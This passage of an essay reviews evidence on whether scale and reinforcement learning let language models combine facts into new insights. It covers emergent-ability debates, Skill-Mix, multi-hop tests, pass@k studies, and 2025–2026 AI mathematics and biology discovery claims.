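A failure that looks like a fault of the training objective can disappear with scale. The largest GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that next-token prediction or the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM used the same objective and the same general kind of architecture, but it scored above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion weights to 540 billion. PaLM's improvement is a reason for caution about Zhang and Chen's results, which come from models with 3.4 million weights.

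Whether a chain of thought helped also seemed to depend on the model's size. Prompting LaMDA to write out its steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only at roughly 100 billion parameters. If that is typical, small models may be unable to combine facts even when they are allowed to write down the fact that links them.

But other things mattered besides size. PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data or differences in architecture may explain this. They also warn that some abilities may never emerge, especially for tasks very unlike anything in the training data.

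### How a score can exaggerate a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these sudden jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

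p²⁰ = exp(−20 × loss per token)

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token, in nats | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

The loss improves in every row, but the number of correct answers barely rises until p reaches about 0.9. A small test makes this worse, because a model that gets 1.2% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test nearly a third of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors aren't really independent, but assuming independence produces curves much like the published ones.

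"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. A larger set of questions showed that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing.

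This objection is only to the claim that the improvement was sudden. Larger models still did better at arithmetic. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for synthesis. A researcher looking for a treatment gains little from a model that gets from Harlow's disease to enzyme K and then names the wrong drug. If a connection requires five steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will get all five right 8% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all five right 77% of the time. A model could therefore become useful for synthesis quite suddenly, even if its ability at each step had improved gradually.

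### Thresholds in the loss

Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists didn't think this objection had fully ruled out emergence. In one reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 base models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests.

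Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. On eight tests, including reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

Du and colleagues found the same threshold on exam questions when they used scores that change gradually. One of these was the *Brier score*, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some of the jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so a lower score is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores

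0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence gets a Brier score of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. That average can fall to 0.75 just because the model becomes less confident, without its learning anything about the answers. In Du's models, the Brier score fell before the threshold, but not below 0.75, the score for uniform guessing. So smooth improvement in this score isn't always evidence that a model is gradually learning the task.

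These results fit the argument that models eventually gain abilities nobody trained for directly as their loss falls. The models were base models, so instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can't explain the results. The results also suggest that size matters mostly because it lowers the loss, and training on more text can lower it too. But the tests don't require a model to connect facts that nobody has connected before, and on the word problems the models could write out their steps. Du and colleagues add that loss figures from different training texts aren't comparable, and that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

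*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that, within single training runs, several measures that can change gradually, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It's still unclear which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms, as happened when Wang's models switched from memorising to composing.

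### From lower loss to combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to show mathematically why a lower loss should make a model better at combining skills. They divide the loss into the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove, and an *excess loss* due to what the model hasn't learned. They use a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to experiments, from DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

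loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.61 is the unpredictability of the text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86. Increasing both numbers tenfold lowers the loss by only 7%, to 1.73, but it roughly halves the excess loss (the part above 1.61), from 0.25 to 0.12. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in the excess loss, so a small improvement in the total can bring a large improvement in ability.

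Arora and Goyal assume that every passage requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. Knowledge of particular subjects counts as a skill. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to interpret the pronoun and the word "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal also assume that multiple-choice questions can test such understanding, and that a model's errors on them closely follow its excess loss. They take the scaling law as given, so they don't explain how training finds a good solution.

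Suppose each passage requires eight skills and the model misunderstands 10% of passages. Because the skills are mixed at random, only a limited share of them can have very high error rates. Arora and Goyal's formula implies that at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of about 31% or less.

Now suppose that a larger model misunderstands only 5% of passages. If we join the passages in random pairs, the model misunderstands part of at most 10% of these double passages. Each double passage involves 16 skills, or eight random pairs of skills, so the same calculation now applies to pairs. The theory therefore guarantees at least as much competence at pairs of skills in the larger model as it did at single skills in the smaller one.

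Halving the errors again gives the same guarantee for sets of four skills, and halving them once more gives it for sets of eight. Suppose that a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, and that each tenfold increase in scale halves the errors. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then perform well on most sets of eight. A list of 10,000 skills contains more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the training text can include only a tiny fraction of them.

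If the assumptions hold, this answers the objection that a model can learn only the combinations it has practised. But the step that joins passages makes this weaker evidence of synthesis than it seems. The two skills in a pair may come from different passages, and the model gets credit for the pair if it understands both. It doesn't have to apply one skill to the result of the other, as it would to get from Harlow's disease to tolvane.

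Real authors also don't mix skills at random, since most keep to their own field. The guarantee covers only most combinations, so the model may miss the most valuable ones. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that models may fail to learn many skills and combinations.

### Combinations too numerous to have been copied

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks several skills and a topic at random, then asks a model to write a few sentences about the topic that use all the skills. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who called victory as certain as an object's fall and would blame any defeat on the uneven ground.

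The results below are for the strictest version, which leaves out common skills and gives no credit for a skill the answer mentions by name. They show how often the best of three attempts got full marks, with GPT-4 as grader. A dash means the researchers didn't run the test.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 3% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
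| Llama 2, 13 billion | 6% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 22% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

Memorised text is unlikely to explain GPT-4's results. The researchers estimated that, in a large public corpus, the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22%. The corpus contains at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, a particular combination of five skills and a topic should appear at most

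0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07 times

So at most about 7% of these combinations appear in the corpus, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of combinations should appear, but it got full marks on 8%, so nearly all of these successes must have been on new combinations. The estimate uses a public corpus as a substitute for GPT-4's undisclosed training data, and the researchers could check only pairs of skills for independence.

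The Llama 2 models share the same training data and methods, so the rise from 3% to 22% is fairly good evidence that size helps. Size was a poor predictor of scores across model families, though. On the same test with two skills, Falcon with 180 billion weights scored 20%, while Xwin, which is built on Llama 2 and has 70 billion weights, scored 38%.

The test covered only instruction-tuned models, because it relies on following a request. It therefore can't separate the effect of next-token training on ordinary text from that of later training. Scores also depended heavily on the grader. In the more lenient version, GPT-4 gave the largest Llama 2 model full marks on 28% of pairs, while the Llama 2 model gave itself full marks on 90%.

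Skill-Mix is stronger evidence against mere copying than for insight. The prompt names each skill, defines it and gives an example, so the model doesn't have to find the skills it combines. The model can also place a metaphor beside a red herring without drawing any conclusion that depends on both.

### Immediate answers from larger models

Two-hop questions come closer to synthesis, because the model can't use the second fact until it has found the entity that links it to the first. Research from 2024 found a clear improvement with model size in the first step, but not in the second. This fits evidence that small models can need another copy of a fact in a later layer to use it as the second step.

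Tests that use real facts have to rule out shortcuts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer the United States simply because it associates her with that country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* To avoid the problem, they excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

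Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created a set of questions to make such shortcuts difficult. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

| Model | Questions that need two facts | Questions that need three facts |
|---|---|---|
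| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would have scored under 5%. On questions that required combining two facts, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro did far better. No model did much better than guessing on questions that required four. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so current models may do better.

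The figures for Claude and Gemini include a boost from *filler tokens*. After the question, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer but give the model more tokens over which to compute. On two-fact questions, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly. He thinks there's a small chance that the model sometimes still produced hidden reasoning, which would make its scores too high.

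Progress was also uneven. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. In another test, Greenblatt asked which element's atomic number equals the mathematician Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini gave the right answer, lead, 80% of the time with filler tokens. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered the two-step and three-step questions perfectly. Looking up entries in a table is easier than recalling facts, but the result suggests that the model can carry out several steps internally and has more trouble when it has to recall the facts from its weights.

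Greenblatt's results are good evidence that large models can combine some stored facts without writing out the intermediate step. They don't contradict Balesni and colleagues' finding that models fail to combine two newly taught facts, because Greenblatt used facts that the models already knew well, such as ages at death and atomic numbers. When he focused on facts he considered better known, Opus 4's accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. In training, models get much less practice with obscure findings, such as those about enzyme K, than with familiar facts, so a high score on Greenblatt's questions doesn't imply that a model could find tolvane.

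### What else changed between generations

Scale here means more weights and more training text, which together lower the loss. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro differ in other ways too. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning and much more text written by other models, and they seldom publish enough detail to show how much each change contributed. The improvement from 9.7% to 60% therefore doesn't show how large the gain from scale alone would have been.

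Synthetic text could have trained the newer models in latent composition, as two-hop statements did for Karmim's small models. With enough such text, a model could improve without getting larger.

Reinforcement learning usually trains models to reason in writing, and it's unclear how much this helps when they have to answer immediately. Instruction tuning may just make a model better at understanding what it's being asked. It can also make size a misleading measure of progress. Wei and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights that, after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rated more highly than much larger models.

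The clearest evidence about base models comes from arithmetic, exams and word problems, while the tests closest to synthesis use models that have had other training. For a more direct test, researchers could follow Du's design and train base models of increasing size on the same text, with related but unfamiliar facts in separate documents. They would then check whether the models began to combine those facts as the loss fell. If they did, scale could make up for the lack of direct reward. If the largest models recalled every fact but still couldn't combine them, even as their exam results kept improving, that would suggest the newer models' success depends on familiar facts or on something developers have added to their training.

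## What reinforcement learning and discoveries by AI show

The language models that are best at combining facts have usually had a lot of reinforcement learning as well as next-token training. Reinforcement learning might create the ability to synthesise, or it might only strengthen an ability that next-token training had already produced. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives some evidence about which happens. The discoveries AI systems have made since 2025 are harder to interpret, because people and other programs also contributed to them.

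### What a reward changes

Where a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic or coding, developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version subtracts the average score from each answer's score to get that answer's weight. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A gradient step raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to the weights.

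Reinforcement learning adjusts the same next-token probabilities that pretraining does, but the model writes the text itself, and the score depends on the conclusion that a whole line of reasoning reaches.

If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This suggests that rewards can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. But a model that gets better at two-step problems may begin to solve an occasional three-step problem, and training can then reward those solutions too.

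### Any of k attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They used a measure called *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

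pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems on 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model does twenty times as well as the base model with one attempt, but the base model does twice as well with 256 attempts, because training has removed the trained model's chance of solving the second problem.

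Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Their mathematical tests used base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. On one test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

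A model that makes many attempts at a mathematical problem may reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models seldom solved. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school-level questions. On a harder competition, it had done so for five of the six problems they could judge. Results were similar on coding problems, where guessing rarely passes all the tests, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

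Another check used *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is lower when a model predicts a text better. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about the same as on the more typical of its own answers. This fits the view that reinforcement learning made some of the base model's existing lines of reasoning more common, but the check covered only two problems.

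Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning neither gives models new ways of reasoning nor fully uses the ones they already have. For each of the six methods they compared, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt was over 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

*Distillation*, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. Distillation is ordinary next-token training on unusual text, so this training can add abilities when the text includes the reasoning. That supports Newman's complaint about what finished text leaves out.

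Solving a problem after many attempts does not necessarily show that a base model already has the ability in any useful sense. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that picked tokens at random would solve every problem if given an astronomical number of attempts. They reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024. This is a good reply for school and competition mathematics, which people have written about at great length, but it may not hold for problems that are less like anything in the training data. The researchers also studied fairly small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether much more of it would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot.

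### New compositions from old skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They made up functions that change a string of letters and gave them uninformative names. For example, if func_16 reverses a string and func_2 repeats it a given number of times, then func_16("abc") is "cba" and func_2(func_16("abc"), 3) is "cbacbacba".

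*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a blog post about the paper (leonericsson, 2025), describes two stages of training. In the first, the model had the definition of one function in its prompt and learned to work out what the function does to a string. In the second, the researchers removed the definitions, so the model had to rely on what it had stored. They then compared two ways of training the model on the results of its own attempts: reinforcement learning, and next-token training on only its correct answers.

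Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. Adding a small amount of practice at applying one function to the output of another also made the model much better at problems with three or more functions, which it hadn't practised. Next-token training on the model's correct answers had no such effect.

The skill also carried over to a different task, in which the model has to reach a target number using given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned to combine string functions did better at this than one that hadn't, provided it had also learned the task's basic skills. It did so without any reinforcement learning on combined number problems.

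Yuan and colleagues think Yue's result depends on choosing problems the base model can already solve fairly often. Their own starting model also caught up with the model trained with reinforcement learning when it had many attempts at problems with one function, and to a lesser extent with two. On problems with three or more, the trained model stayed well ahead even when both had many attempts.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend an ability beyond what a model could do before. It is weaker evidence that next-token prediction can't teach the same thing, because the comparison used only a small set of correct answers that the model had written itself. A model trained this way doesn't learn from its wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning makes the tokens in them less likely. Large-scale pretraining on varied text could also have effects that training on a small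 set of string problems doesn't.

The task also leaves out the hardest part of an insight, which is noticing that two pieces of knowledge belong together. The model has to recall what the functions do, but the prompt lists which ones to combine and in what order, and the model can write down each intermediate string.

### When rewards fail to teach composition

Other researchers have had less success. *OMEGA* (2025) uses a set of mathematical problems to test whether models can go beyond what they have practised. It reports that after reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often got more than 69% of problems right on each skill alone, but in almost all cases failed when a solution required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

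This is consistent with Yuan's finding that practice at single functions isn't enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it. The researchers trained models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If a model's earlier next-token training had included worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning made it much better at chains of three to five parts. If that training had covered only the separate skills, reinforcement learning on the same long chains didn't help. The paper concludes that rewards can extend a model's ability to combine skills but, in this setting, can't create it.

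The two results may differ because of how often the models earned a reward. If a model gets one attempt in 20 right, about one in three groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer for the training to reinforce. If it gets one attempt in 100,000 right, only about one group in 12,500 will. Yuan's model started with combinations of two functions, which it could plausibly solve now and then. The model in *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three parts and had no examples of composition, so it may hardly ever have succeeded.

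*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It recommends that developers reward whole chains of steps that a program can check. Patel guessed that laboratories already do something similar, using problems that can be solved only by combining two fields. If he is right, much of recent models' ability to combine fields may come from problems that developers chose for this purpose. But reinforcement learning could help only after the models had solved some of those problems, and those first successes would have to come from next-token prediction or from examples.

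### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

A developer can also combine the two kinds of training by rewarding a model for thoughts that help it predict ordinary text. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write short thoughts at many points in web text and then predict what came next. Thoughts that made the real continuation more probable than the model's other thoughts did became more likely. *RLP* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, compares each thought with no thought at all. For a single token, the reward is

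reward = ln p(next token | text, thought) − ln p(next token | text)

Suppose a detective novel is about to name the culprit, and the model gives the right name a probability of 10%. It then writes a thought about the mud on the gardener's boots, which raises the probability to 50%. The reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, or 1.61 nats. A misleading thought that lowered the probability to 5% would get a reward of −0.69. The novel itself supplies the right name, so the method needs no separate answer key and can use any text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, uses a simpler rule, in which the model thinks, names the next token, and gets a reward only if that token is correct.

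Quiet-STaR raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights on mathematical word problems from 5.9% to 10.9%, without training on such problems. RLP raised the average score of a model with 12 billion weights on a set of mathematical and scientific tests from 42.8% to 61.3%. These gains suggest that ordinary text contains evidence about how to reason that plain next-token training doesn't fully use. All three methods started from models already trained on a great deal of text, so they don't test Han and colleagues' proposal to begin with reward.

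The reward still measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote. If the next sentence of a text repeats a popular mistake, a thought that leads to the mistake earns a higher reward than one that leads to the truth. When the model reads the veterinary paper on tolvane, a thought about Harlow's disease earns no reward, because it doesn't make the rest of the paper easier to predict. This kind of reward helps a model find connections that the text depends on, but doesn't reward it for finding others.

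### The first claims of discovery

In early 2025, Cole Wyeth made a blunter version of Patel's complaint in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He claimed that language models had not produced a single novel connection or insight in any area of science. Clear counterexamples were hard to find at the time.

Google announced a candidate that February. Its AI co-scientist uses several copies of Gemini to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses about a scientist's question. Microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis matched what they had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The system had one of their earlier papers, which contained part of the answer. So this was probably a synthesis, but the scientists had chosen the question, supplied some of the premises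 and already done the experiments.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the models then revise the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. People supplied the question and the test, and an evolutionary search selected which programs to build on. The models' weights stayed fixed during the search, so whatever the models contributed came from earlier training, which included more than next-token prediction.

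Some claims of discovery by AI were wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. This was useful, but it wasn't discovery. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

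### Proofs that nobody had written

The evidence was much stronger by the middle of 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom regards the solutions to this and two other famous problems as a turning point in what AI can do in mathematics. He says many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, unlike these three.

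In August, OpenAI's model Astra produced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One of the results closely resembles the tolvane story. Mathematicians had long wondered whether all *groups*, which are structures used to describe symmetry, can be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones. Astra found that at least one can't. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

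The article treats this as patience in assembling pieces rather than a profound leap. That may be fair, but assembling pieces is still synthesis. It is a weaker example of unprompted insight, because OpenAI chose the problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two earlier models later proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, those models already had the ability and only needed someone to give them the problem. But by then people knew that the problem had a solution and what the answer was.

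Announcements like these are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies report successes without failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test designed to avoid these problems. Bloom picked 68 of the most difficult and interesting Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in *Lean*, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human guidance or internet connection, but could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematical papers.

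GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. Because each problem was open, the model can't have copied a complete solution from its training data, and a checker accepted only proofs of exactly the stated conjecture. The two solutions show that a model can solve open problems without help during the attempt. The low score also suggests that such successes are rarer than readers might assume from the announcements, although it may understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the results that the argument relies on.

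Adamczewski and Bloom think that most of these problems will probably need important new ideas, but they note that solutions to open problems often come from recombining existing techniques. Experts may need a long time to tell which kind a particular solution is.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. OpenAI's next release solved many of them at once. Those solutions came from a different model than Astra, and OpenAI chose the budget and methods, so they don't raise Astra's score of 3%.

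### Seven hundred manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts from a model that OpenAI has not named. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which fall into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the published results cover roughly one problem in eleven. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

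About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These results are the most secure, though people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For the rest, people have to check the proofs themselves. Within a day or so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even if many of the unchecked manuscripts are wrong, the Lean proofs alone would be far more than Wyeth's claim allows.

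It's less clear who asked the questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this from Scientific American, and it has not published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the release may include something closer to unprompted insight than any earlier case, since choosing a question worth answering is a large part of insight. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it does without seeing the prompts and the failed attempts.

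Even the origin of the ideas can be in doubt. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but it does not record where the argument came from.

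### An enzyme beside a repeating pattern

Biology's closest match so far to Patel's example is a search that Anthropic ran with its model Claude. The company's scientists asked it to find "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in a huge database of DNA sequences. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and wrote a report about it for the scientists.

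Nobody had asked the agent to look for repeating patterns. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, said that the system "had to use its own judgement about what was interesting", which he considers a real change from analysing a dataset on request. The agent may also have connected the repeat it found with the history of *CRISPR*, the bacterial system now used for gene editing. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in DNA, which is a reason to think that another repeat might matter.

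But the finding's novelty and value are in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the system as a discovery made with only high-level direction, and acknowledges that its function is still unknown. The work has not been peer reviewed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding and that he had shared it with Claude through a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers the dispute.

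Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that human knowledge and direction shaped the search more than the company's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior experts in the field. If either is right, people supplied part of what looked like the agent's judgement by choosing which database to search and which enzymes to look for.

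No program can check whether a pattern matters. Scripps News reports Sudre's caution that most of the work comes after noticing an interesting pattern, in turning it into useful knowledge. A model might therefore be able to search for patterns without being able to tell whether it has found anything worth reporting.

### How much of this came from prediction

AlphaEvolve's matrix method and Astra's two Erdős solutions show that a model built on next-token training can make discoveries, whatever next-token prediction fails to reward. The results are new, and anyone with the right software can check them.

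These discoveries don't establish that next-token prediction was enough. All the systems had further training of some kind, and the companies haven't published enough detail to separate its effects from those of next-token prediction. Most also worked within a larger search, whether an evolutionary program, a ranking of hypotheses or 950 agents working in parallel. These searches resemble Gwern's daydreaming loop, with Lean or an automatic test as the critic, although neither Lean nor the program that starts the agents contains any knowledge of groups or enzymes.

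Researchers could test this with pass@k by giving Astra's own base model the 68 Erdős problems, with the same tools and very many attempts, and counting how many it solves. If it eventually solved the same problems as Astra, reinforcement learning would have made an existing ability more reliable. But if the base model could solve one of them only once in a million attempts, at $300 an attempt, the test would cost $300 million for that problem alone, and a thousand failed attempts would be very weak evidence that the model couldn't solve it. For problems this hard, it makes little practical difference whether the ability was absent or too rare to find.

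The comparison would be harder still in biology. A computer can reject a million bad proofs with little effort, so a mathematical system needs to be right only occasionally. Each promising enzyme takes laboratory work to test, so a model that produced a thousand false leads for every real one would be of little use. These cases also don't refute Zahavy's argument about new axioms, because none of them clearly involves a new fundamental theory. The successes so far come mainly from fields where the questions are clear and the answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning also works best in those fields.
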